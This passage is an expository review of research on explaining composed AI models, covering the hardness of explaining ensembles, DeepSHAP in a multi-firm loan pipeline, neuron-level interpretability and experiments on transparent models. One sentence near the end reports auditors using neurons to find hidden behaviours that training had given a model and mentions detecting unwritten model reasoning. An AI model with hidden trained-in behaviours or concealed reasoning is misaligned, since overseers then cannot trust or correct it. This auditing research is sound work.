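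These proofs need checking like any other evidence. An earlier paper argued that finding the smallest sufficient reason is in the "harder" class for random forests (ensembles of voting trees). Bassan and colleagues found a gap in the argument and supplied a different proof.

### Two linear models that never both say yes

Two linear models can be harder to explain together than either one is alone. For example, a hypothetical lender charges high interest and wants customers who carry some risk, but not too much. It scores each customer by adding up points for four yes-or-no facts, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. One model outputs yes if the total is at least T, which means the customer is risky enough to be profitable. The other outputs yes if the total is at most T. Approval requires a yes from both, so the total must be exactly T.

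With T = 16, an applicant can be approved in two ways, because 3 + 13 and 3 + 5 + 8 both make 16. With T = 17, approval is impossible, because the 16 combinations of facts produce only the totals 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13, 16, 18, 21, 24, 26 and 29. The lender therefore refuses everyone, so a sufficient reason for a refusal need not include any facts about the applicant.

Someone who looked at one model at a time would not learn this. Each model's explanation is accurate, but nobody can get a loan by following them. For example, an applicant with 3 + 13 = 16 points finds out that the total is one point too low. If the 5-point fact later becomes true as well, the total rises to 21 and the other model rejects the application because the total is four points too high.

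The subset-sum problem is to determine whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target, T. It is NP-hard. A proposed combination is easy to check by addition, but no known method finds one efficiently for every list. Bassan and colleagues use this problem in their proof, with yes and no swapped. Their pair of models outputs yes if either member does, so it outputs no only when the total is exactly T. The lender's rule is equivalent to a majority vote among three models, one of which always outputs no.

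Checking a sufficient reason is therefore hard with only two linear models, and a similar argument shows the same for finding the smallest change. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is also hard with two models, because it requires determining whether a reason containing no facts is sufficient. Bassan and colleagues proved that this problem reaches the "harder" class with five linear models. Counting completions and computing Shapley values are hard even with one linear model.

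The difficulty appears only when there are many inputs and the weights have many digits. Suppose the lender used 60 facts, each worth at most 99 points. A computer could go through the facts one at a time and keep a list of the totals found so far. No total could exceed 5,940, so the list would stay short and the job would take well under a second. With 30-digit weights, almost every combination could have its own total, and the list could grow to about 10¹⁸ entries.

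Points-based scores like the ones in the loan system have short weights, so the theorem does not prevent us from explaining two of them together in practice. Barceló and colleagues similarly found that counting completions in one linear model is easy if the weights are small whole numbers. Even with long weights, a computer can efficiently approximate the count for that model. However, Bassan and colleagues proved that counting completions and computing Shapley values remain hard for a vote among many linear models, even if every weight is short.

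### Many tiny parts or a few larger ones

Dividing a system into very small pieces does not, in general, make the five questions easier. Bassan and colleagues proved that all five remain hard for ensembles whose members have a fixed maximum size, whether the members are trees, linear models or neural networks.

For example, a bank might have 100 warning rules, each about no more than three facts, and refuse anyone to whom at least one rule applies. One rule might cover applicants who have just moved, have no employer on file and gave a phone number that does not match. The bank can turn these rules into a majority vote by making each rule a tiny decision tree that votes to refuse if the rule applies, then adding 99 models that always vote to refuse. If even one rule applies, at least 100 of the 199 votes are for refusal, which is a majority.

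A clerk can check any one of these rules in seconds. But to find out whether the bank could ever approve anyone, the clerk has to find a set of facts that triggers none of the 100 rules. This is a version of the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem. The difficulty comes from combining the rules, so shortening each one does not remove it.

The difficulty can also arise without voting. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) examines trees, lists of if-then rules and sets of such rules, both alone and in majority votes. It covers 2,304 cases, which differ in the model, the kind of explanation and the limits on size. The researchers found that a sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped is easy to find for a single tree but can be hard to find for even one set of short rules. A long list of simple rules is likewise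 a combination of many parts, even when it is counted as one model. They also found efficient methods for ensembles of a few trees with few leaves, or a few rule lists with few rules.

Reducing the number of trees does help. Each leaf of a tree, the end point of a branch, covers a set of applicants who get the same vote. If an ensemble has k trees with m leaves each, a computer can go through every combination of one leaf per tree, check whether any applicant could reach all of those leaves, and work out the result of the vote. There are at most mᵏ such combinations. Three trees of 32 leaves give 32³ = 32,768, which a computer can check almost instantly. A hundred trees of the same size give about 10¹⁵⁰, far too many to list.

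For any fixed number of trees, four of the five questions can therefore be answered in polynomial time. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is hard even for one tree, although it is still easy to find a sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped. Two linear models can be harder to explain than three trees because a tree has a separate leaf for each case, while a linear model with 60 inputs covers about 10¹⁸ input combinations with 60 weights.

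Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones if explanations matter. This is good advice for someone who will get the explanations from a computer, but less helpful to someone who wants to read the model. Three trees of 32 leaves each might fit on three pages, but a single tree that showed how they vote together could need thousands of leaves.

### Neural networks and separate inputs

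Combining neural networks creates no such gap. Bassan and colleagues proved this by placing the networks side by side and adding a final layer that counts their votes. The result is one larger network, which a computer can build in polynomial time. Any efficient method for explaining single networks would therefore work for the ensemble too. But this is no reason to prefer neural networks, because most of the five questions are already as hard for one network as for an ensemble of trees.

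Neural networks are also combinations of simple models in series. In the networks that Barceló and colleagues studied, each unit is a linear model, except that any negative output is replaced with zero. Finding the smallest change is easy for one linear model but NP-hard for a network of them, even with only a few layers. The number of layers may also matter. Under a further unproved assumption, and with limits on the length of the weights, Barceló and colleagues showed that the smallest change is strictly easier to find in networks of six layers than in networks of 36.

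Explanations of a combined model can be easy to compute even if its components are opaque, provided the components do not share inputs. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that give each input its own component, which may be a neural network, then add up the components' weighted results and compare the sum with a threshold. With 20 inputs that can each take ten values, there are 10²⁰ possible combinations, but a computer needs only 200 component runs to find every component's result for every value of its input. It can then rank the inputs by how far each could move the total, and use this ranking to efficiently check sufficient reasons, find the smallest one, and find the smallest change that would alter the model's output.

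On these three questions, opaque components with separate inputs can be easier to explain together than two readable linear models that share inputs. This supports the view that the connections between parts can matter more than the parts. This kind of explanation is limited, though, because it may show that the applicant's income guarantees a refusal without showing why the network gives that income so few points.

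The advantage also depends on how the designer represents the inputs. If the components are neural networks and each input can be any number in a range, all three questions become hard again. Counting completions is hard even when the inputs take few values, and so is computing Shapley values for a yes-or-no decision. *Additive Models Explained* suggests grouping inputs into bands and rounding the weights, so that all five questions can be answered efficiently. A bank could sort incomes into ten bands, for example, but its model would then treat all incomes within a band as the same.

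### How far the results apply

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no method can efficiently explain every possible ensemble, but a particular bank's ensemble may be easy to explain. Researchers have turned tree ensembles into logical formulas and used general-purpose solvers to find sufficient reasons for their predictions. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on the worst case as a limitation of their approach, and suggest looking for the features of models that determine how hard they are to explain in practice.

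The proofs also assume that whoever answers the question has all the components. With the three loan models on one machine, a computer could quickly find the smallest change the applicant needed. This was a corrected phone record and one fewer missed payment, which would raise the credit score to 575. But three firms held the models and did not share them, so an efficient algorithm would not have helped.

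Most results for ensembles concern voting, whereas the bank feeds two scores into a third model. Bassan and colleagues show that their hardness results also hold when a final model combines the others' yes-or-no outputs, provided that the final model is of a type that can represent a majority vote. Whether the favorable results for small numbers of trees also hold depends on what the final model does. The practical methods that pass attributions back through a pipeline need separate tests.

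*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026) studies systems that keep responding to new events, where a sufficient reason can be a set of events from one run. Checking such a reason is complete for PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that researchers believe is larger. This is hard because it requires checking a condition for every way a run could continue, so the difficulty can arise even in a system with one component.

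Another limitation is the type of explanation chosen. A strict sufficient reason must hold for every possible combination of the remaining facts, including combinations that no real applicant has, so it may be too long to explain much. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) discusses a looser version, which requires the result to stay the same only with a certain probability, such as 95 per cent.

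For a single decision, the looser version can be harder than the strict one. Finding a probabilistic reason from which nothing can be dropped is NP-hard even for one tree. The strict version is easy because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when a fact is added, whereas adding a fact can lower a probability. In the bank's tree, refusal has a probability of 7/8 when nothing is known about the applicant, but only 3/4 once the debts are known to be low. A computer therefore cannot rely on dropping facts one at a time, because dropping two together may work even when dropping either alone does not.

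The difficulty disappears for questions about the average over all applicants. Adding a fact never lowers this average, and Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that a computer can then efficiently find an irreducible set of facts for a tree. The same is true of any model, even a neural network, if the probabilities come from a fixed set of past cases. An auditor asking which facts generally determine the bank's decisions may therefore get an answer more easily than an applicant asking about one refusal.

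*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reviews proofs about how hard it is to compute explanations that describe which changes to the inputs would or would not alter a result. It reports that the difficulty varies greatly with the model and the type of explanation, and is still unknown in many cases.

These definitions measure how quickly a computer can answer questions about a model, not how well a person can understand it. A linear model with 10,000 inputs is highly interpretable for three of the five questions because a computer can answer them quickly, but the smallest sufficient reason for a refusal might contain 400 facts. Barceló and colleagues say they do not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, and they note that most definitions refer to human understanding. A person can also understand a model that a computer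 cannot analyze quickly. A shopkeeper could learn the lender's two rules in a minute, but with enough facts and long enough weights, no known algorithm could reliably tell whether the lender would ever approve a loan.

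## Methods that join explanations of parts, and how they tested

The proofs about combined models assume that whoever wants an explanation can run every component, but the three firms in the loan system may keep their models secret. Chen and colleagues designed a method for this situation and called it DeepSHAP in their 2021 preprint and Generalized DeepSHAP in the 2022 journal version. Each firm explains only its own model, and the firms then pass the explanations backwards from the final decision to the facts that the scoring companies hold.

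### Passing shares back along a chain

DeepSHAP compares the applicant with another case, called the baseline, and divides the difference between their results among the applicant's facts. Suppose a scoring company computes a score c = 4a + 2b from two facts, and a bank computes its result as y = 3c + d, where d is a fact the bank holds. The applicant has a = 2, b = 1 and d = 5, which gives a score of 10 and a result of 35. The baseline has zero for every fact, so its score and result are both zero.

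The bank starts by explaining its own model. The score contributed 3 × 10 = 30 to the result and d contributed 5, so the bank tells the scoring company that the score's share is 30. The company knows that a contributed 8 of the score's 10 points and b contributed 2. It multiplies both numbers by 30/10 and sends back 24 for a and 6 for b. The joined explanation is 24 for a, 6 for b and 5 for d, which add up to 35.

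Chen and colleagues proved that the shares add up to the change in the final result, however long the chain. A firm's shares add up to the change in its own score, so after rescaling they add up to the amount the firm has to divide. They also proved that the shares are exact Shapley values if every model in the chain is linear. The whole system in this example reduces to y = 12a + 6b + d, which gives the same shares of 24, 6 and 5.

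Lenders often use cut-offs, which can make the two answers differ. Suppose the score is c = 2a + b, and the result is 1 if c is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. An applicant with a = b = 1 has a score of 3 and a result of 1. The bank attributes the whole result to the score, and the company reports that a supplied two of the three points, so chaining gives a 2/3 and b 1/3. But neither fact alone can bring the score to 3, so whichever is added second changes the result from 0 to 1. The Shapley value for the whole system averages over both orders, which gives each fact 1/2. The chained answer differs from this even though both firms explained their own models exactly.

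The joined answer also depends on how the firms happened to build the system. If the score were a + b and the cut-off 2, the bank would still make the same decision for each combination of yes-or-no facts, but chaining would give each fact 1/2. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee "implementation invariance", under which systems that always produce the same results receive the same explanation.

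When facts inside a score cancel each other, the explanation leaves them out. If one fact adds 45 points to a credit score and another subtracts 45, the score equals the baseline's, so the bank gives it no share for the credit company to divide between the facts. The applicant hears about neither fact, although correcting the bad one would raise the score by 45 points.

Even so, the applicant with the old phone number would have learned from DeepSHAP about the phone record and the missed payments, neither of which the loan officer mentioned. Suppose the baseline is an approved applicant with five years of history, no missed payments and no recent move, whose fraud score is 10 and credit score is 620. Either of the refused applicant's scores alone would have caused a refusal, so the bank assigns half of the refusal to each. The credit company assigns its half to the two missed payments. The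 fraud company divides its half into about 0.32 for the move and 0.18 for the phone number.

Shapley values for the whole system would be 2/3 for the missed payments and 1/6 each for the move and the phone number, because the missed payments are enough for a refusal while the other two facts matter only together. Chaining therefore understates the contribution of the missed payments. The applicant cannot learn from either set of numbers that correcting the phone record alone will not get them a loan.

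The explanation also depends on which baseline the prediction is compared with. Chen and colleagues explained one model's estimate of a 74-year-old man's risk of dying within 15 years. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex had large shares. When they compared him with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more. Chen and colleagues recommend averaging over many baselines from a suitable group. Firms in a chain must all use the same baselines, so a bank and its scoring companies would need to agree on whom to compare applicants with.

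The firms never show one another their models, but a simple model is hard to keep secret this way. A bank that knows how many payments an applicant missed could use the returned share to calculate the weight a linear credit score gives each missed payment.

### The loan test

To test the method on loans, Chen and colleagues used real applications from homeowners for credit secured on their homes, with a record of whether each borrower repaid within two years. For the simulation, they gave the "fraud" model three facts about the opening of accounts and the credit model nine facts, mostly about payment history. They gave the bank model the remaining ten facts and the scores from the other two models. They trained all three models to predict repayment, so the "fraud" model did not detect fraud. If one borrower repaid and another did not, the bank model ranked them correctly about 68 per cent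 of the time.

Passing the shares back showed that the fraud score relied heavily on how long ago the applicant opened their oldest account, and the credit score on the number of months since the applicant last fell behind on a payment. Oddly, a low number of months counted in the applicant's favour. This may be because the data must contain some number for people who have never fallen behind, and a low one would make them look like recent defaulters. The shares alone cannot show whether this is the reason, because they show that an input mattered but not what its values mean.

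Chen and colleagues checked the shares with an ablation test. They explained the system's outputs for 1,000 applicants using 100 baselines, replaced the five facts that had the largest positive or negative shares, and measured how far the output moved. DeepSHAP performed about as well as the best alternatives, KernelSHAP and IME, which estimate Shapley values by running the whole system on many samples, and it was several orders of magnitude faster. It did much better than LIME, which approximates the system near one applicant with a simpler model, and was about ten times as fast. All three alternatives need access to every model in the chain, which separate firms may refuse to give.

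In another test, Chen and colleagues used a model that predicts deaths from health surveys and changed the body weights in part of the data from kilograms to pounds. They then treated the formula that measures the model's error as one more component and passed shares of the error back to the inputs. Among people who had died, the shares showed that body weight was causing many wrong predictions. The fault was hard to see among survivors because the model associated higher weight with survival, so the mistake made its correct predictions more confident.

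Chen and colleagues suggest using DeepSHAP to debug models or find scientific leads. For high-stakes decisions, they say it may be better to compute exact values or use interpretable models. They add that neither may be possible when separate firms own the models, and they still call DeepSHAP promising in that situation. Lending is an awkward case because it is both a high-stakes use and their main example of firms that will not share their models. An applicant could reasonably use the shares to decide which records to ask about, but should not treat 0.32 as an exact measure of how much the move counted against them.

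In 2025, Bassan and colleagues proved that exact Shapley values are hard to compute for many kinds of ensemble, which helps explain why someone might accept an approximation. Other researchers have moved away from dividing a result into shares and instead ask what a person needs to know about how the components work together.

### Components that give reasons to one another

DeepSHAP works backwards from a decision the system has already made, while *Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023) proposes that components explain themselves while the system is still deciding. The paper treats a machine such as a self-driving car as a hierarchy of subsystems that communicate in a common symbolic language, which uses statements about named things instead of raw numbers. Each subsystem justifies its output to the others with an internal explanation. The machine also combines the underlying reasons into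 an explanation of the whole system for a person, mostly as a chain of causes, in as much detail as the person needs.

Suppose a car's camera software reports a parked van, but its radar reports the same van approaching at 40 kilometres an hour. A component that receives both reports can reject the claim that the van is parked, while one that receives only a final "safe to turn" signal cannot detect the conflict. In the loan system, the fraud company would send "recent move, phone number does not match" with the score of 80. If the applicant had already given the bank a new number, the bank's software could stop the refusal and have a person check.

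This would address the narrow interface that kept the officer from learning about the phone number, but it would not catch every error. For example, if both scoring companies bought the same outdated address, their reasons would agree and both would be wrong. Someone also has to translate the output of an opaque camera model into symbols, and the translation may not match what the model responded to. *Accountability Layers* is a one-page outline with no test results, so it doesn't show how often such checks would prevent a failure. Researchers have since run experiments on the related task of finding the component at fault in teams of language-model agents.

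### Explaining the joins

Merry and colleagues regard feature attributions as possible evidence for an explanation, which also needs a hypothesis, a claim people can understand about what part of a model does. They define an "annotation" as a part of a model together with a hypothesis about it and evidence that the hypothesis is true. The evidence can be a proof or an experiment, as long as the intended audience accepts that kind of evidence.

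Their criterion requires leaf annotations for the basic parts and composition annotations for the places where parts join. For the loan system, it might produce the following annotations.

| Part | Hypothesis | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud tree | A score above 60 requires both a recent move and a phone number that does not match | Read the tree's three leaves |
| Credit score | Each missed payment costs 45 points | Read the weight |
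| Bank's tree, where the scores join | A high fraud score or a low credit score is enough for a refusal, so an applicant with both has to fix both | Run the tree on all four combinations |

The hypothesis about the bank's tree is missing from both the officer's explanation and the shares.

A model meets the criterion if someone can write valid annotations for every part and every join, ending with a claim about the whole model. Merry and colleagues distinguish a model that could have such an explanation from one that already has it, so an auditor can count the parts and joins that still need work. Meeting the criterion is enough to show that a model is explainable, but a model that fails it might be explainable in some other way. They demonstrate the method by fully explaining PREDICT, a model used clinically in New Zealand to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease.

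Once an analyst has explained a join, later steps can use the result without going back to the parts. For example, if two effects of age combine into a U-shaped risk curve, the next annotation can refer to the curve. The number of annotations also stays manageable. Every join combines at least two parts, so a model with 100 parts has at most 99 joins to explain.

Checking the annotations can be much harder than writing them. Anyone could write "no applicant can pass all of these rules" about a bank's 100 short warning rules, but the hardness proofs imply that no efficient method can check every such claim, assuming P ≠ NP. The criterion also represents a model as a diagram in which information flows one way. If a refusal lowers an applicant's credit score before their next application, this creates a loop, which an analyst would have to redraw as a sequence of steps. The diagram can include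 loan officers and managers only if someone can describe their behaviour as a function of what they see.

### How finely to divide a model

Merry and colleagues let analysts choose the parts. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, warn that a bad choice can make the explanation fail, because even perfect descriptions of badly chosen parts will not combine to explain the whole. Their example is a network that identifies animals and their colours. The network's original structure mixes the two tasks. If researchers can redraw it as one mechanism for animals and another for colours, without changing what the network does, two short descriptions are enough.

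Gauderis and colleagues set two requirements. The explanation must be faithful, which means that someone could rebuild the behaviour of each part from its description, to within a chosen tolerance. Among the faithful explanations, the best is the one that takes the least information to state. The total has three terms:

description length = wiring + parts + interpretation

Wiring is the length of the description of how the parts connect, and interpretation is the effort needed to relate the parts to ideas people already have.

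Dividing a model more finely makes each part simpler but adds connections between parts, which also have to be described. Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing a fraud model as a single block takes 1,000 lines. One analyst divides it into 20 parts that take ten lines each, plus 50 lines for the connections, for a total of 250. Another divides it into 200 parts of one line each. The parts still take 200 lines, but if the connections now take 900, the total of 1,100 is worse than not dividing the model. Even the division into 20 parts would be a mistake if the parts didn't match any ideas a fraud investigator could recognise and explaining them took another 1,000 lines.

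This quantifies the concern about very small parts. A reader may understand all 200 parts without effort and still have most of the explanation left to learn.

The tolerance needs to be chosen carefully when one component's output is compared with a cut-off in another. Because the bank's limit is 60, a description that reproduces the fraud score to within two points can give the wrong decision for an applicant who scores 59 or 61. Gauderis and colleagues let users choose how to measure errors, so a bank could demand more precision near its limit. The fraud company would have to know the limit to do the same.

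*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* is theoretical and includes no user tests. Its measure of complexity assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which the paper describes as a poor model of a human reader. The paper also discusses the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. The hope that shorter descriptions will also be easier to understand depends largely on this conjecture, though the theorems do not.

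### Readable neurons

The same questions apply inside a single neural network, where the parts are neurons. Until recently, many researchers thought neurons were the wrong parts to describe. One neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign that networks use the same neuron for unrelated concepts because they have too few neurons to give each concept its own.

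*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that the older view rests on a misreading of the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to establish that view. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. Other neurons seem to expand from detecting one idea to detecting related ones. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", in which the i and the y are no longer next to each other.

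Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimates that about 90 per cent of these halves in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. The new figures come from preliminary audits and depend on how much weak activity is included and what counts as a single job.

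Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions of neurons in another open model. They gave each description to a second AI model, which used it to distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The second model also predicted the neuron's activity word by word. Switching the neuron off caused damage, and substituting the predicted activity undid 73 per cent of the damage that this procedure could repair, at least where the neuron was strongly active. These results are much better evidence than a description that only sounds plausible, but they concern one neuron at a time.

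*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, supports the claim about individual neurons. It examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. One neuron adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of when this neuron is active does not mention John, so someone relying on it would know when the neuron was active but not what it passed on to the rest of the network.

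Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. Most of these neurons are readable because they represent ideas related to the fact, but no single neuron explains the model's answer, so someone still has to explain how they combine.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata that measured 23 open models, gives a clearer idea of the size of that job. For each token, a word or part of a word, the researchers kept only the most active neurons and counted how many a model needed for its error to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent, the same figure Tigges and colleagues had used in a test on one model. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the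 number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If each neuron had a 15-word description, the descriptions for a single token in the largest model would run to more than four million words, not including any explanation of how the neurons interact.

That is the requirement for preserving nearly all of a model's predictions. Explaining one particular answer may take far fewer neurons, and inneratom-ai credit earlier research with finding small groups of neurons that account faithfully for particular behaviours. Their post is recent and they invite corrections, but their counting method is simple, and the number of neurons needed rose with model size in all four families of standard models they tested.

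The late-2026 findings therefore explain most of the parts of some networks, but not yet any large language model as a whole. In Merry and colleagues' terms, researchers have made rapid progress on leaf annotations and have barely started on composition annotations. This difference may also mean that two seemingly conflicting figures in the dispute are both roughly right. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the understood portion of leading models' inner workings at less than 0.01 per cent, while Cammarata's 90 per cent refers to neurons with one main job. In October, before the tests by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap came out, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch.

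Partial understanding of a network can still be useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had given to a model, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards uses that don't require a complete account of the network. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now prioritises work that could help with safety within about 18 months, partly because of the need to investigate real incidents and to detect reasoning that models do not write down. Lindsey does not say that the older goal is impossible.

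### Testing an explanation without a reader

Most of these tests measure fidelity, the match between an explanation and the model's behaviour. Fidelity matters because an applicant who acts on a false explanation wastes their effort. But an explanation can pass a fidelity test and still be misleading. In the example with the cut-off at 3, removing either fact changes the result from 1 to 0. The chained shares (2/3 and 1/3) and the Shapley values (1/2 each) would therefore both pass an ablation test, although only the chained shares suggest that a matters twice as much as b.

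Removing inputs can also create combinations of values that no real applicant could have. The simulated fraud model used the times since an applicant opened their oldest and newest accounts. Replacing one of these with an average could produce an applicant whose newest account is older than their oldest. The model will still score this applicant, but the score may reveal little about how the model treats real applicants.

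The neuron tests come closer to measuring understanding, because the second AI model had to use the descriptions to make predictions. A person might use the descriptions less well, especially if they had to combine thousands of them. The loan applicant's task is harder than prediction, because they have to work out from shares of 0.5, 0.32 and 0.18 that they must both correct the phone record and have fewer missed payments on file. A computer can confirm that the shares add up to 1, but researchers have to give applicants the numbers and watch what they do to find out whether they would know what to do next.

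## Experiments with people who were given a transparent model

A person who uses a model's output to make a decision, such as a loan officer or a judge, is the next component in the system. The decision depends on how they combine the output with other information. One argument for readable models is that they help people notice what a score leaves out, and researchers have tested whether transparency does this.

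### Pricing apartments with a clear or hidden model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same predicted price and the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area and how many bedrooms and bathrooms it had. The groups differed only in whether the model they were shown used two of the facts or all eight, and whether they could see its weights. The two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

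In the first experiment, each of these four groups had about 250 people, and a fifth group of the same size had no model. Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price after each one. They then saw twelve more without learning the prices. For each apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model overpriced them because it did not account for how the two numbers relate. The more extreme of the two, which the researchers made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms.

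Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured three outcomes. The first was how accurately people could guess the model's predictions. People who saw the weights of the two-input model did this better than any other group.

The second was how closely people followed the model on ordinary apartments, where following it usually helped. People with the clear two-input model followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model. Participants with either model were more accurate than those without one, but on average they would have been even more accurate if they had copied the model's price.

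The third question was whether people corrected the model's mistakes. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. For the less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups with a model did not differ significantly in how far they departed from its price. People with no model priced that apartment more accurately than people who had one.

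The later experiments changed parts of the procedure to find out why transparency had made people worse at correcting the largest mistakes.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did people who saw the weights correct extreme mistakes less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original procedure | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, to match typical US homes | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they saw the model | No significant difference |
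| 4 | 800 | Nobody guessed the model's prediction, and half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

### Why predicting the model did not help people correct it

Predicting a model and catching its mistakes require different knowledge. People needed the weights for bathrooms and floor area to predict this model, but to correct it they had to notice that a third bathroom is worth little in a one-bedroom apartment, which is a fact about homes rather than about the model. People with the clear two-input model could see that it gave bedrooms no weight, but they did not make a larger correction as a result.

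Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The weights may have distracted people from the apartment itself by giving them more numbers to read. People may also have anchored, which means staying close to a number they already had in mind. People who understood the model guessed correctly that it would predict a high price, and that guess was on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People who could not see the weights often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low a prediction, which may have pulled their own estimate in the right direction.

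The third experiment fits both explanations, because participants had already looked at each apartment and had their own earlier price in front of them. In the fourth experiment, participants did not first guess the model's prediction, and those who saw the weights still did worse, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation. A message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the difference, which supports the idea that the weights had distracted people. The first two experiments also fit this idea, because people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output, following it and pricing ordinary apartments. However, the researchers had not planned to test for this pattern.

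The weights did help the researchers, who could see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and used this to design the unusual apartments. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. A developer looking for faults has time to try strange cases, whereas a loan officer usually sees one case at a time and may have little reason to suspect it. A readable model can therefore help developers find and fix faults but do little to protect against them in daily use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them.

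The experiments assigned participants to versions at random, so the differences between the groups are good evidence that the presentation caused them. But the experiments used one kind of model and one task, and the participants were members of the public whose jobs did not depend on the answers. No participant priced more than 22 apartments. Staff who used a model for a year might learn its weak points, or they might stop checking it. They might also correct it more or less often if a manager questioned every departure from it.

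Giving people a model has also had disappointing effects in experiments that weren't about apartments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) combined the results of many experiments and found that, on average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that the design of such experiments may be partly responsible. People learn how far to trust their own judgement and an AI's advice by finding out which answers were right, and experimenters do not always tell them.

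This objection applies in part to the apartment experiments. Participants learned the real prices of the practice apartments, but never found out that the model had overpriced an unusual one. A fairer test of transparency's effect over time would be to show people several of these mistakes and then check whether those who knew the weights recognised the next one more quickly.

### Reading a model and understanding it

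Transparency can also mislead people about a model that is small enough to read. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) cites a study in which people were shown a drawing of a decision tree and asked to name its most important input. They tended to choose the one at the top, which is not always correct. In the bank's tree, an applicant has to pass all three tests, so the bank could put them in any order without changing any decision. An applicant who saw the tree might still conclude that the fraud score matters most because the tree tests it first.

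Sokol and Vogt argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension. Someone also has to work out what the model's structure means in a particular situation, which requires technical knowledge and familiarity with the subject. Software can do some of this reasoning. For example, it can compare two neighbouring leaves of a large decision tree and tell an applicant which change would move them from one to the other. The applicant would get an answer that accurately describes the model without having to read the tree.

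The apartment experiments support the claim that transparency is insufficient. Whether it is necessary depends on what the person wants to do. Sokol and Vogt acknowledge that software can find a truthful statement of this kind by trying different inputs on a black box, although the statement covers only one case. That may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but not for an auditor who needs to know how the model treats everyone.

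People also differ in which explanations they value. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked members of the public to rate six kinds of explanation for decisions in written scenarios, which included a refused loan and a medical diagnosis. For a refused loan, the six kinds would be:

- a complete list of the causes
- a description of what would have had to be different
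- a comparison with someone who got a loan
- a comparison with the applicant's own situation at a time when they would have qualified
- a brief account of someone else who was refused
- a full account of someone else who was refused

Participants did not generally find comparisons with a different outcome the most understandable or preferable, although earlier writers had recommended them because people naturally explain things to one another that way. Ratings depended on the decision, on personal traits such as participants' usual way of making decisions, and on how much mental effort the explanation took. A bank using one format for every applicant would suit some better than others.

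But ratings don't reliably predict what people will do with an explanation. In the first apartment experiment, people given the clear two-input model reported more confidence in their model than people given the hidden eight-input model did, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. Participants who rate explanations for an imaginary loan decision also don't have to act on them, so the explanation they like best might not help them get a loan.

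### A public risk score in a Wisconsin court

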